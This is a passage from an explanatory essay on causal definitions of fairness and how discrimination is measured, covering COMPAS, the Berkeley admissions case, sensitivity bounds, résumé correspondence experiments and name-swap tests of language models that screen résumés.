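Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, apply business necessity separately to each part of the gap between groups. A part that a court does not accept as a business necessity must be zero in the predictions, while a part it accepts must be as large in the predictions as in the recorded outcome. Accepting no part leads to demographic parity, and accepting every part leads to predictive parity, under which people with the same prediction have the same rate of positive outcomes whatever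 their group.

They apply this to COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe to predict reoffending, using data from Broward County, Florida. They imagine a court that allows racial differences resulting from age and sex, but none that come directly from race or through criminal history and the current charge. These are the gaps between non-white and white people, in percentage points:

| Part of the gap | Recorded reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Corrected predictions |
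|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Through criminal history and charge | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Through age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The imagined court would rule against Northpointe on both the direct and indirect parts, since it allows neither and both are nonzero. It would pass the corrected predictions, whose direct and indirect parts are statistically indistinguishable from zero. A court that accepted criminal history would instead compare Northpointe's 7.7 with the recorded 5.1. Plečko and Bareinboim call their choice of what the court allows arbitrary, and they could not have derived it from the data.

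Matching an accepted part to the recorded outcome is reasonable only if that outcome is unbiased. If performance is a business necessity for the firm with biased supervisors, the firm's predictions would have to reproduce the whole 10-point gap in ratings, including any markdown due to the supervisors' bias. The same problem arises if the authorities are more likely to detect reoffending in one racial group than in another.

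### Who gets into the data

The three-step calculation assumed that background factors have the same distribution in both groups. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) point out that researchers normally expect this only in a randomised trial. For law school applicants, the assumption means that if the men who applied had been born female, they would on average look just like the women who did apply.

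In the 1950s, many of those men would not have gone to college, let alone applied to law school, if they had been born female. Similarly, suppose a disability halves the time a student can study, and an applicant with that disability has average results for a disabled applicant. She is probably exceptional, because most people in her position never applied. But the model ranks her only against other disabled applicants, so it estimates that she would have been average without the disability.

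Fawkes and colleagues assume that sex is as good as random in the general population. They show that the models can then give the right counterfactuals if the dataset covers everyone or is a random sample. If selection into the dataset depends on both sex and the other variables, the counterfactuals are right only if the effects of selection cancel exactly, and they see no obvious reason for this to happen among law school applicants. They do not extend the assumption about sex to race, which is related from birth to family education, wealth and neighbourhood.

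The assumption demonstrably fails in the Adult dataset. The dataset includes people from census records who meet fixed conditions, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100. Women are 0.475 times as likely as men to be included, but a woman in the census records who meets the conditions is certain to be included. For the usual models to be correct, her probability of inclusion had she been a man would have to be 1/0.475, or about 2.1, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

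Fawkes and colleagues conclude that the analyses of the Adult dataset by Chiappa and by Nabi and Shpitser did not meet the conditions that guarantee path-specific effects are identifiable. Without that guarantee, there is no longer a reason to trust that the data determine the published estimates, though the estimates may still be correct. A predictor that is counterfactually fair under one of these faulty models still satisfies demographic parity in the dataset, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that it achieves nothing more.

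An analyst can avoid the problem by using a narrower counterfactual and asking whether the school would have admitted the same applicant had her sex been different at the moment she applied. Her grades and test scores were fixed by then, so the analyst changes only the recorded sex. This is close to the question in a disparate treatment case, but it leaves out any discrimination that affected the grades.

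### The objection that everyone would prefer another policy

Even with a correct causal model, enforcing one of these definitions may be a bad idea. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulated a college with 100,000 applicants and limited places. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect both their preparation and their test scores. The college sees only race and test scores. It wants students who will graduate, and it wants to admit more people from the group with fewer opportunities.

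For each causal definition they tested, the researchers found the policy that best served these aims while satisfying the definition. In every case, another policy produced more graduates and admitted more applicants from the disadvantaged group. Anyone who values both goals would prefer that other policy, however they weigh the two. The researchers prove that this happens for almost every distribution of applicants under most of the definitions, including counterfactual and path-specific fairness.

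In the simulation, the best policy under either of those two definitions was a lottery that gave everyone the same chance of admission. Under counterfactual fairness, the chance of the applicants most likely to be admitted must equal the average chance of the people they might have been in the other group. If they might have had any test score there, that average can equal the highest chance only if everyone in that group has the highest chance. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in the first group must have it too.

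Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge an exception when changing someone's race would shift their test score by a constant. The college can then use a different cut-off for each group. With the test scores above, cut-offs of 70 for group 0 and 60 for group 1 would be counterfactually fair if the correlation between a person's two scores were exactly 1. If the correlation were 0.9, only a lottery would be counterfactually fair. Whether a fair college may use its test at all therefore depends on this correlation, which nobody can measure. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider constant shifts unlikely in practice, but the strongest models from Kusner and colleagues assume them.

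The lottery result also applies only when the definition compares people with identical recorded variables. Some path-specific definitions compare broader groups, but the policies that satisfy them are usually still worse on both goals. Another definition, counterfactual predictive parity, requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. An efficient policy can sometimes satisfy it.

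One reply is that the theorem covers only people who judge a policy by whom it admits. The efficient policies set a separate cut-off for each group, so someone who objects to any use of race in admissions would reject them whatever the results. Someone who thinks the college owes applicants a fair procedure could likewise prefer such a procedure even if it led to fewer graduates.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to choose policies by their expected consequences, including their effect on diversity. A college that does this doesn't have to divide the influence of race into fair and unfair paths, but it still has to use its records to predict who would graduate. Those records leave out everyone it rejected and may be biased for those it admitted.

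## Bounds, tests and sensitivity analysis: what the data can still rule out

Records may rule out some amounts of discrimination even when they cannot show exactly how much occurred. In the first version of the diploma example, the effect of the unfair path could be anything from −0.5 to −0.3, which rules out zero. The ends of such a range are its bounds, and how far apart they are depends largely on what the analyst assumes about hidden causes.

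### Listing every way a person could respond

*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a general method for finding bounds. It requires a causal graph and variables with a finite number of values. It works even if the equations relating the variables are unknown and the records leave out common causes.

Any number of hidden factors may affect whether a firm hires someone. But with two groups and two possible decisions, there are only four ways in which an applicant's group can matter:

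| Response type | Decision if in group 0 | Decision if in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Hire | Hire |
| Only in 0 | Hire | Reject |
| Only in 1 | Reject | Hire |
| Never | Reject | Reject |

Suppose 50 people from each group apply, and the firm hires 30 from group 0 and 20 from group 1. Nobody can tell which type a particular applicant is, but the numbers of each type must reproduce the records:

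```
group 0:   always + only in 0 = 30      never + only in 1 = 20
group 1:   always + only in 1 = 20      never + only in 0 = 30
```

Every mix of types that satisfies these equations, with no negative numbers, is a causal model that fits the data. The average effect of belonging to group 1 is the share of applicants who are "only in 1" minus the share who are "only in 0". A linear program finds the bounds, which are the smallest and largest effects these constraints allow. The effect is lowest, at −0.6, if the 30 people hired from group 0 and the 30 rejected from group 1 are all "only in 0". It is highest, at 0.4, if the 20 rejected from group 0 and the 20 hired from group 1 are all "only in 1". No method could narrow this range without further assumptions, because the four types cover every possible model.

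If no hidden factor is related to both group membership and hiring, each type must be equally common in both groups. This constraint narrows the range to a single value, −0.2, the raw gap in hiring rates.

The same procedure works for path-specific effects. Each variable has its own list of types, and the type of a recanting witness specifies its value under both settings of the protected attribute, information that experiments cannot supply.

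### What the bounds looked like in simulations

Wu and colleagues tried the method on simulated data in which the protected attribute, two mediators and the decision were all binary. They wrote the equations that generated the data, so they could calculate the true effects.

In one dataset without hidden common causes, the true effect along the chosen paths was 0.1793. The method bounded it between 0.1772 and 0.1836, while an earlier method gave bounds of −0.2605 and 0.2656. Wu and colleagues counted an effect as fair if its whole range was within 0.1 of zero, unfair if the whole range was more than 0.1 from zero, and undetermined otherwise. The new bounds therefore showed the decisions to be unfair, whereas the earlier ones left the effect undetermined.

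They also bounded the total effect of the attribute for four kinds of people with different values of the mediators:

| True effect | Earlier bounds | New bounds | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3438 | 0.0878 to 0.5049 | 0.0878 to 0.5049 | Undetermined |
| −0.0557 | −0.4383 to −0.0212 | −0.0783 to −0.0212 | Fair |
| 0.2318 | −0.1192 to 0.2979 | 0.1282 to 0.2847 | Unfair |
| 0.0800 | −0.2101 to 0.2070 | 0.0110 to 0.1499 | Undetermined |

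The second dataset had a hidden common cause, and the method placed no limit on its influence. The bounds on the path-specific effect were now one unit apart for all four kinds of people. For one kind, the bounds were −0.4548 and 0.5452, and the true effect was 0.1507. The bounds were this far apart because the data determined only one of the two rates being compared and the other could be anything from 0% to 100%, so even the sign of the effect remained unknown.

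Wu and colleagues also used a version of the Adult census data with 65,123 records, reducing seven of its variables to two values each. They bounded the effect of the protected attribute on income for eight combinations of age, education and marital status. By their threshold, four of the ranges indicate unfairness, one indicates fairness and three are undetermined, compared with four undetermined under the earlier method. The ranges are fairly narrow, at most 0.27 wide, but this comparison assumes no hidden common causes. The selection problem that Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic found in the Adult data is a reason to doubt the causal model it relies on.

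The method takes a lot of computation in larger graphs. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause has 4 response types. With two causes it has 16, with three it has 256, and with five it has more than 4 billion. The method also has to combine the types of different variables. Wu and colleagues point out that only the variables responsible for the problem, such as a recanting witness or the variables that a hidden cause affects, need response types, which can make the program much smaller.

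### The Berkeley admissions case

The best-known dispute over hidden causes concerns graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to 101 departments in the autumn of 1973. The overall admission rate was about 10 points higher for men, but rates within departments were roughly equal. In 1975, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell traced the gap to women applying more often to departments that were hard to get into, and concluded that there was no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees. If one department admits 60% of both men and women and another admits 20% of both, and three quarters of men apply to the first while three quarters of women apply to the second, the university will admit 50% of men and 30% of women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

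The statistician William Kruskal objected that comparing men and women within departments can mislead if a hidden factor affects both where people apply and whether they get in. His example was an applicant's state of residence. Skill in a department's subject could have the same effect. Suppose half of men and half of women are highly skilled, but only the highly skilled women apply to a certain department, while men apply regardless of skill. The department admits 60% of highly skilled men and 20% of other men, and its rates for women are 20 points lower at each skill level. It therefore admits 40% of the men who apply and 40% of the women, so the two rates are equal even though the department discriminates heavily against women.

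Most later discussions of Berkeley assume that no such factor exists. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* drops that assumption and works out what can still be concluded from the records. It still assumes that no hidden factor affects both an applicant's sex and either their choice of department or the admission decision.

Suppose 20% of women and 20% of men apply to a department, and it admits half of each group. If everyone had applied there and the department had treated them all as women, it would have admitted at least 10% of them, since it admitted 10% of all women, and at most 90%, since it rejected another 10%. The same limits apply if it had treated everyone as a man, so the direct effect of being a woman is between −0.8 and 0.8. The range is this wide because the records contain almost no information about how the department would have treated the 80% who applied elsewhere.

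In general, the bounds for department d are

```
lower = P(admitted, d | woman) + P(rejected, d | man) − 1
upper = 1 − P(rejected, d | woman) − P(admitted, d | man)
```

If the lower bound is above zero or the upper bound is below it, sex must have directly affected admission. Checking for either case amounts to testing the instrumental-variable inequalities, which Judea Pearl derived in 1995 for a different purpose. The re-analysis tested them on the six largest departments by drawing a million sets of admission probabilities that were plausible given the records, and none violated the inequalities. The paper's estimates imply that every department's range runs from below −0.6 to above 0.6. The paper concludes that whether Berkeley discriminated is "undecidable".

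Given the assumptions, a violation would have shown unfairness, but a violation was always unlikely. A department could admit every woman and reject every man without violating the inequalities, as long as fewer than half of each sex applied there. A hidden factor could explain that pattern without unfairness if only highly qualified women and unqualified men chose the department.

Even if hidden factors were ruled out, the data could not conclusively show that there was no discrimination. The paper gives an example in which sex changes the decision on every applicant, but a coin flip for each one determines which sex is favored, so half of each sex gets in. Equal admission rates within departments are therefore compatible with a direct effect of sex, although unequal rates would still show unfairness.

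The assumption about hidden factors also changed the result in another case. Thijs Bol collected data on 5,239 PhD students at a large Dutch university, which awarded the distinction "cum laude" to 6.57% of men and 3.68% of women. Unlike at Berkeley, the gap remained within academic fields. If there are no hidden causes, the awards were unfair. If a hidden factor may affect both a student's field and the chance of a distinction, fairness is again undecidable from sex, field and award alone. The re-analysis did not use Bol's data on supervisors and dissertation committees.

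### Limiting the strength of hidden causes

Assuming that hidden confounding does not matter can be naive, and allowing it any strength often leaves nothing to report. Sensitivity analysis covers the cases in between by assuming that the confounding is no stronger than a stated amount, calculating the bounds, and repeating this for larger amounts.

A number called Γ (gamma) is a common measure of how strongly the hidden factor is related to group membership. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, learning a person's value of the hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds that they belong to group 1 by at most Γ. When Γ is 1, the hidden factor is unrelated to group membership. When Γ is 2 and the groups are equally common among these people, group 1 makes up between one third and two thirds of those who share any given value of the hidden factor.

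In the hiring example, where the firm took 30 of 50 applicants from group 0 and 20 of 50 from group 1, the bounds are:

| Γ | Effect of belonging to group 1, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −20 |
| 1.2 | −27 to −12 |
| 1.5 | −33 to 0 |
| 2 | −40 to 10 |
| No limit | −60 to 40 |

The range first includes zero when Γ is 1.5, so a hidden qualification of that strength could account for the whole gap. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants have the qualification, 30 from group 0 and 20 from group 1, and the firm hires exactly those 50 while ignoring group membership. An analyst would report that belonging to group 1 reduced people's chances of being hired unless a hidden factor changes the odds of membership by a factor of 1.5 or more.

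*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) recommends reporting this tipping point when nobody knows how strong the hidden confounding is. An analyst with relevant expertise can instead limit its assumed strength by comparison with a recorded variable, for example by arguing that family background is no more closely related to race than criminal history is. Either way, someone has to judge whether a hidden factor of that strength is plausible, because this cannot be determined from the data. The tipping point makes that judgement more specific. Researchers have also applied sensitivity analysis to police use of force.

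Schröder and colleagues derive bounds for the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap, and train neural networks to keep the worst case close to zero. They compared three networks on simulated data with a hidden cause of both the protected attribute and the outcome. In one setting, the direct effect in the ordinary network's predictions was between 0.06 and 0.14. A network trained to be fair assuming no hidden causes reduced this to between 0.05 and 0.06, and the new method to between 0.00 and 0.01. The bounds contained the true effects whenever Γ was large enough.

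This protection can greatly reduce accuracy. Across four strengths of this kind of confounding, the ordinary network ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 75% to 86% of the time. The robust network did so 52% to 76% of the time, so at its worst it was barely better than chance. Some loss is appropriate, because the protected attribute directly affected the simulated outcomes and a fair model should not reproduce that effect.

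Schröder and colleagues also predicted the prison sentences of drug offenders in a US survey of inmates, setting Γ to 2. The ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the robust network predicted similar lengths for both. The researchers attribute the original difference to historical bias, but the true fair sentences are unknown, so the similar predictions do not show whether the correction was the right size. Raising Γ from 1 to 4 during training increased the prediction error only slightly.

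Their method would not answer Kruskal's objection. The re-analysis of Berkeley notes that the method allows only for hidden causes that affect the protected attribute. Kruskal's hidden cause instead affects department choice and admission. An analysis can therefore be robust to very strong confounding of one kind but offer no protection against another.

### Small errors in the records

Sensitivity analysis can also show how much an audit depends on accurate and complete records. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, studied three problems: wrong outcome labels, people missing from the data, and other policies of the same firm that affect the outcome. For instance, if a bank charges one group higher interest rates, people in that group become more likely to default, and the bank then appears justified in refusing them loans. All 14 benchmark datasets they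 examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

They trained a model on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds, then allowed up to 5% of the labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. Within those limits, the true violation of equalized odds could be as large as mathematically possible. Small errors can have this effect because equalized odds compares small subgroups. Suppose a file of 1,000 people contains 40 members of group 1 who are labeled positive. If 5% of the labels may be wrong, all 40 of those labels could be wrong, along with 10 others. Those 10 could belong to members of group 1 who were wrongly labeled negative, which would make them the only qualified people in the group. The model might have accepted all 10 or none, so its true acceptance rate for qualified people in group 1 could be 100% or zero.

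This is a worst case, and real errors are unlikely to follow this pattern, but an auditor needs a reason to think the errors are more evenly spread before ruling it out. Across the datasets, demographic parity was the most robust measure and predictive parity the least. Demographic parity does not use the outcome, so wrong labels cannot affect it, but for the same reason it cannot take legitimate differences in outcomes into account.

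A single assumption can remove most of the uncertainty. In the COMPAS data, the recorded outcome is whether the authorities detected a new offence, and some people reoffend undetected. Suppose that everyone recorded as reoffending really did, and that within each racial group detection is unrelated to the model's prediction. The detected reoffenders are then a representative sample of all reoffenders in their group, so the share whom the model wrongly called low-risk is the same in both, no matter how many offences went undetected. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely and the model uses related information, the second assumption fails and the estimate can be wrong even though it looks precise. Fawkes and colleagues therefore recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and then adding more, to see which produce the result.

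### How many people a path harms

Most of these bounds concern averages, which hid the women who lost out in the software job advertisement.

Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, bound the share of people whom a treatment makes worse off, separately for its direct effect and its effect through a mediator. In the notation for nested counterfactuals, where higher outcomes are better, the two shares are

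```
direct harm     = P( Y(1, M(0)) < Y(0, M(0)) )
indirect harm   = P( Y(1, M(1)) < Y(1, M(0)) )
```

Even a randomised trial can only bound these shares, because nobody experiences both conditions. The trial shows how common each outcome is in each condition, which limits how many people can be worse off. If half of people would see the advertisement as men and half would see it as women, then between 0% and 50% would see it as men but not as women.

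Recorded characteristics can narrow the range for the share of people harmed. In the half of people with high scores, all the men see the advertisement and none of the women do, so being a woman would stop anyone in that half from seeing it. It would stop nobody in the other half. If sex does not affect the score, the share of people harmed is therefore exactly 50%. Yan and colleagues calculate bounds for each group of people with the same characteristics and then average them, which gives a range at least as narrow as the one calculated from the overall rates.

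The shares of people harmed by the direct and indirect effects do not add up to the share harmed overall. If the direct effect harms half of people and the indirect effect harms the other half, but in each case the other effect exactly offsets the harm, then each effect harms 50% of people and nobody is worse off overall. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, the direct effect was positive on average but harmed 41% of people. The best possible bounds on that share were 22% and 45%.

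Yan and colleagues applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to better-off neighbourhoods. Previous studies had found that the offer improved adults' mental health on average. Allowing for sampling error, they estimate that the offer worsened the mental health of 27% to 54% of adults in ways unrelated to neighbourhood poverty. For harm through neighbourhood poverty, the range was 0% to 97%, which rules out almost nothing. The lower figure of 27% includes any worsening, however slight. It also depends on the assumption that no hidden factor affects both neighbourhood poverty and mental health, which randomising the vouchers does not guarantee.

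Yan and colleagues designed the method for treatments and distinguish it from measures of fairness between groups. Applying it to race or sex would require the same strong assumptions as other path-specific effects do. It would then address how many people lost something because of their group, a question that a court or an employer might well ask.

### Acting on a range that includes zero

A range that includes zero can also include large effects, so including zero is not evidence of fairness. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.1 can approve the decisions if the effect is between −0.01 and 0.02, but learns very little if it is between −0.45 and 0.55. Reporting only "no significant discrimination" would hide the difference between these two results.

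When the range extends beyond the tolerance on either side, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Someone who sues for disparate treatment must prove it, so such a range does not help them. A regulator who approves lending models in advance could instead require the bank to show that the whole range is within the tolerance. Schröder and colleagues build this rule into their networks, and it can make a model nearly useless for prediction. Both rules allow mistakes, and which mistakes are worse depends on the harm to applicants and firms, not on the data.

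Sometimes a decision does not depend on the sign of the effect. Suppose the firm with the biased ratings concludes that supervisors took between −1 and 4 points off everyone in group 1, and it promotes people whose true performance is at least 65. An employee in group 1 rated 66 has a true performance of at least 65 and should be promoted, even though the firm does not know whether its supervisors were harsh or lenient. An employee in the group rated 60 has a true performance of at most 64 and should not be promoted. The firm needs a better estimate only for those rated from 61 up to just under 66, and it could get one by measuring their output directly.

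## Experiments that change only the signal of group membership

Many of the bounds were wide because the records left out things the decision-maker knew about each person. Researchers can avoid this problem with a correspondence study, in which they send employers fictitious applications. The employers know only what the researchers wrote about each applicant. The researchers assign the names at random, so a strong applicant is as likely to have a name typical of one group as of the other. If one group's names get more replies, and the difference is too large to be chance, the names must have caused it.

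### Two résumé experiments

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent out the 4,870 résumés that Zhang and colleagues later used to test their desert decision method. Earlier researchers had trained pairs of actors to apply for the same jobs, but two actors are never identical, and these actors knew what the study was about. Using fictitious applicants avoids both problems.

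The study ran in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002 and covered more than 1,300 newspaper ads for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. The researchers usually answered each ad with two stronger and two weaker résumés, and chose at random which résumé of each kind would have a Black-sounding name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, choosing ones much more common in one racial group than the other, and dropped any that people in Chicago could not readily associate with a race.

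Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The first group needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and the second about 15. A White-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience.

Employers called nobody for 83% of the advertisements. They favoured the White-sounding names for 8.4% and the Black-sounding names for 3.5%. An employer who picked one of the four résumés at random would choose a Black-sounding name half the time, so the 3.5% does not prove that some employers preferred Black applicants. Four applications are too few to distinguish one employer's preference from chance.

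Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications to 108 very large firms. They applied to up to 125 entry-level jobs at each firm, each in a different county. Most jobs received eight applications, half with distinctively Black names and half with distinctively white ones. Within 30 days, firms contacted 25.1% of the white applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants.

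The gap varied widely between firms, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black names, using a method that limits the expected share of wrongly identified firms to 5%. They found no significant average gap between men and women, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Neither preference was visible in the average, just as the pattern in the software job advertisement was not visible in the equal overall rates.

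White applicants received 9% more contacts than Black applicants, whereas in the older study, from 2001 and 2002, they received 50% more callbacks. The smaller gap does not show that discrimination declined, because Kline and colleagues studied only very large employers, which may discriminate less than small ones. Their applicants were also much more likely to get a reply, which makes the same gap in percentage points smaller in relative terms.

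### What else a name can signal

The researchers randomised names, and a name can suggest class as well as race. Among girls born in Massachusetts, 91.7% of those with the White-sounding names from the first study had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61.0% of those with the Black-sounding names. An employer who cared only about family background could therefore have produced a racial gap in callbacks.

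Bertrand and Mullainathan found that names associated with better-educated mothers did not get more callbacks than other names of the same race and sex. Among the Black women's names, Aisha had the highest figure for mothers' education (77.2%) and the lowest callback rate (2.2%), while Latonya had the lowest education figure (31.3%) and a callback rate of 9.1%. This is weak evidence because the study used only nine names for each race and sex, but Kline and colleagues used more names and also found no significant differences between first names of the same race and sex.

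Both checks compare names within a race, so they would miss an assumption that employers apply to every Black-sounding name. If employers thought that Aisha and Latonya both came from poor families, the two names could get equally many callbacks even if assumptions about class explained the whole racial gap. The first study has another result that makes this less likely. The researchers also assigned addresses at random, and applicants from wealthier neighbourhoods got more callbacks. If Black-sounding names mainly suggested poverty, a wealthier address should have helped those applicants more than it helped applicants with white-sounding names, but it did not.

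In 2016, the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described race as a "bundle of sticks", meaning a collection of traits that researchers can study one at a time. A name is one of these traits. On this view, a résumé study measures the effect of a racially distinctive name, which may differ from the effect of a photograph or an accent. The study also provides little direct evidence about Black applicants whose names are not distinctive.

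Some employers may not notice the name or associate it with a race. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, shows how to adjust for this. If 80% of employers understood the names as intended, the 3.2-point gap in the first study would imply a gap of 3.2 / 0.8 = 4 points among those employers. The calculation assumes that the names had no effect on the other 20%. Most studies do not ask employers what race they perceived, so the 80% would have to be a guess or come from a separate survey.

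### Unequal variation at a hiring threshold

In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that these studies can mislead even if employers believe the two groups are equally good on average. A study can find a gap when employers are unbiased, or find no gap when they are biased. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, traces the problem to differences in how much each group's unobserved quality varies.

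Suppose an employer wants to interview people whose quality is at least 70. Researchers set the part of quality that appears on the résumé, x. The remaining part averages zero in both groups, but its standard deviation is 10 in group 0 and 5 in group 1. The employer cannot see this part, but knows how much it varies and can work out each applicant's chance of reaching 70. If callback rates match those chances, and the employer takes d points off everyone in group 1, the rates are

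```
group 0:   Φ( (x − 70) / 10 )
group 1:   Φ( (x − d − 70) / 5 )
```

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This gives:

| Résumé quality | Group 0 | Group 1, no markdown | Group 1, 5-point markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 80 | 84% | 98% | 84% |

When the employer applies no markdown, a study that uses weak résumés finds a 14-point gap in callback rates in favour of group 0. Applicants with weak résumés need exceptional unobserved quality to reach 70, and such people are rarer in group 1. A study that uses strong résumés finds a 14-point gap in favour of group 1. If the employer marks group 1 down by 5 points, the study with strong résumés finds equal callback rates and misses the markdown.

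Whether the gap without a markdown is a false alarm depends on what the study is meant to detect. The employer still treats identical résumés differently because of group membership. Bertrand and Mullainathan argue that using race this way meets the legal definition of discrimination, whatever the motive. Neumark notes that American employers are not legally allowed to rely on assumptions about racial differences in traits they have not observed. The objection therefore barely weakens the evidence that employers treated these applicants unequally. It does more to weaken estimates of d and the inference that a firm that treats strong applicants equally would also treat weak ones equally.

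Neumark's correction requires résumés that vary in quality. In the example with a markdown, raising quality from 60 to 80 moves group 0 from one standard deviation below the threshold to one above it, and moves group 1 from three below to one above. Group 1 moves four standard deviations and group 0 moves two, so group 1's unobserved quality must vary half as much. The employer would call half of group 0 at a résumé quality of 70 and half of group 1 at 75, so the markdown is 5 points.

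This works only if each point on the résumé raises perceived quality equally in both groups. If the employer gave group 1's credentials half credit, group 1's callback rate would respond to them as if the group's unobserved quality varied twice as much. A study that varies several credentials allows a partial check, because greater variation in one group's unobserved quality should weaken the effect of every credential in that group by the same factor. But a uniform discount on all of group 1's credentials would also pass this check.

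In the first résumé study, a stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. The difference between the two increases is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, employers may have discounted Black applicants' credentials, or they may have believed that Black applicants' unobserved quality varied more. Under the second explanation, the gap in callback rates understates how much employers marked down Black applicants, because greater variation helps a group when employers call back only a few exceptional applicants.

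Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to the 10 existing studies with suitable data. The original results all indicated discrimination. After the correction, the evidence of discrimination in rental housing remained, but just over half of the estimates for jobs fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Correcting for variation usually makes an estimate less precise, so an estimate can lose significance even when there was discrimination. Still, the many résumé studies that find a gap are weaker evidence about the size of employers' markdowns than their agreement suggests.

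### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

Some critics reject the idea of changing a person's race and nothing else. Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of a Black person and a white person who have the same prior record and were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who discuss this kind of case, point out that the prosecutor would expect to see a Black arrestee there but not a white one. The same place of arrest therefore has a different meaning in each file.

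In their view, a racial category consists partly of the traits and circumstances that society associates with it, such as living in certain neighbourhoods, so holding those constant removes part of what race is. Kohler-Hausmann concluded in 2019 that racial discrimination cannot be defined as the effect of race in a causal model that treats race as a separate factor. Sen and Wasow would instead study one trait at a time and set aside the effect of the whole category.

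Leavitt argues that both sides wrongly assume a causal effect must be defined with everything else held equal. Membership of a racial category depends on actual or presumed descent, so a white person arrested in Brownsville is unusual but still white. Researchers can compare Black and white people in identical circumstances, which gives the "all-else-equal effect". They can also compare Black and white people who are each in circumstances typical of their own race, which gives the "within-race effect".

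A single randomised experiment can measure both. For an unbiased estimate, every prosecutor must have the same chance of receiving each kind of file, and the experiment must include every combination of race and circumstances that matters to the comparison. Race can be related to neighbourhood in the files, because the researcher decides afterwards how much weight to give each combination.

Leavitt demonstrates this with an experiment by Zárate and colleagues (2024), in which Hispanic adults in the United States rated a fictitious politician from 0 to 1. The researchers randomly described the politician as Latino or white and varied the language and accent of a recorded speech. Leavitt combined the ratings of the partly Spanish speeches with data on real candidates for the House of Representatives who advertised in Spanish:

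| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, white candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating, Latino candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of real white candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Share of real Latino candidates | 17% | 83% |

With the accent held constant, the candidate's ethnicity makes almost no difference, and the all-else-equal effect is −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03). The within-race effect weights each rating by how often real candidates of that ethnicity have that accent:

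```
(0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62) − (0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63) = 0.10
```

Its confidence interval is 0.04 to 0.15. Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates if a native accent is part of what makes a candidate Hispanic. Someone who considers accent a separate trait could reply that these voters like native Spanish, whoever speaks it.

The within-race effect is therefore a poor measure of discrimination when some of the differences between groups are legitimate. In the diploma example, the firm hired every graduate and nobody else, so the all-else-equal effect of belonging to group 1 is zero, while the within-group effect is the full 30-point gap. If the diploma were a fair requirement, using the within-group effect would mean treating the whole legitimate difference as an effect of group membership.

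Leavitt also allows mixed effects, which hold some traits constant and let others vary with race. In a study of police use of force, a researcher might compare Black and white civilians who are equally likely to be openly carrying a weapon, but let their clothes and neighbourhoods differ as they usually do between the two groups. Carrying a weapon may justify force, but clothes and neighbourhood do not. Someone must decide which traits are legitimate reasons for different treatment before the effect can be measured, since this can't be determined from the experiment.

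### Language models that screen résumés

Employers increasingly use language models to score résumés. Researchers can test a model more thoroughly than they can test a human recruiter, because they can submit the same résumé twice, changing only the name, and compare the scores. If the model scores consistently, the difference shows how the name affected that résumé's score. Researchers can then count how many applicants a change of name would harm, whereas studies of human recruiters can usually only put bounds on that number.

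Iso and colleagues (2025), among others, have used names in this way to test language models. These name-swap tests measure the effect of changing the name while everything else stays the same. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) object in *PopResume* that putting names on résumés at random breaks the real relationship between group membership and qualifications. A name-swap test therefore cannot show how much of the gap between real men and women would come from their names and how much from their education and experience.

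To preserve that relationship, Yu and colleagues used population statistics to create 60,884 fictitious résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They drew realistic combinations of sex, race, age, state and education from a US census survey, and years of experience from a long-running household survey. First names followed national records by sex and age, and surnames followed census figures by race.

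Yu and colleagues simplify their picture of the population by assuming that first names do not depend on race. Black applicants in their data are therefore no more likely than white applicants of the same sex and age to be called Lakisha, so the résumés lack the signal that the first résumé study relied on most.

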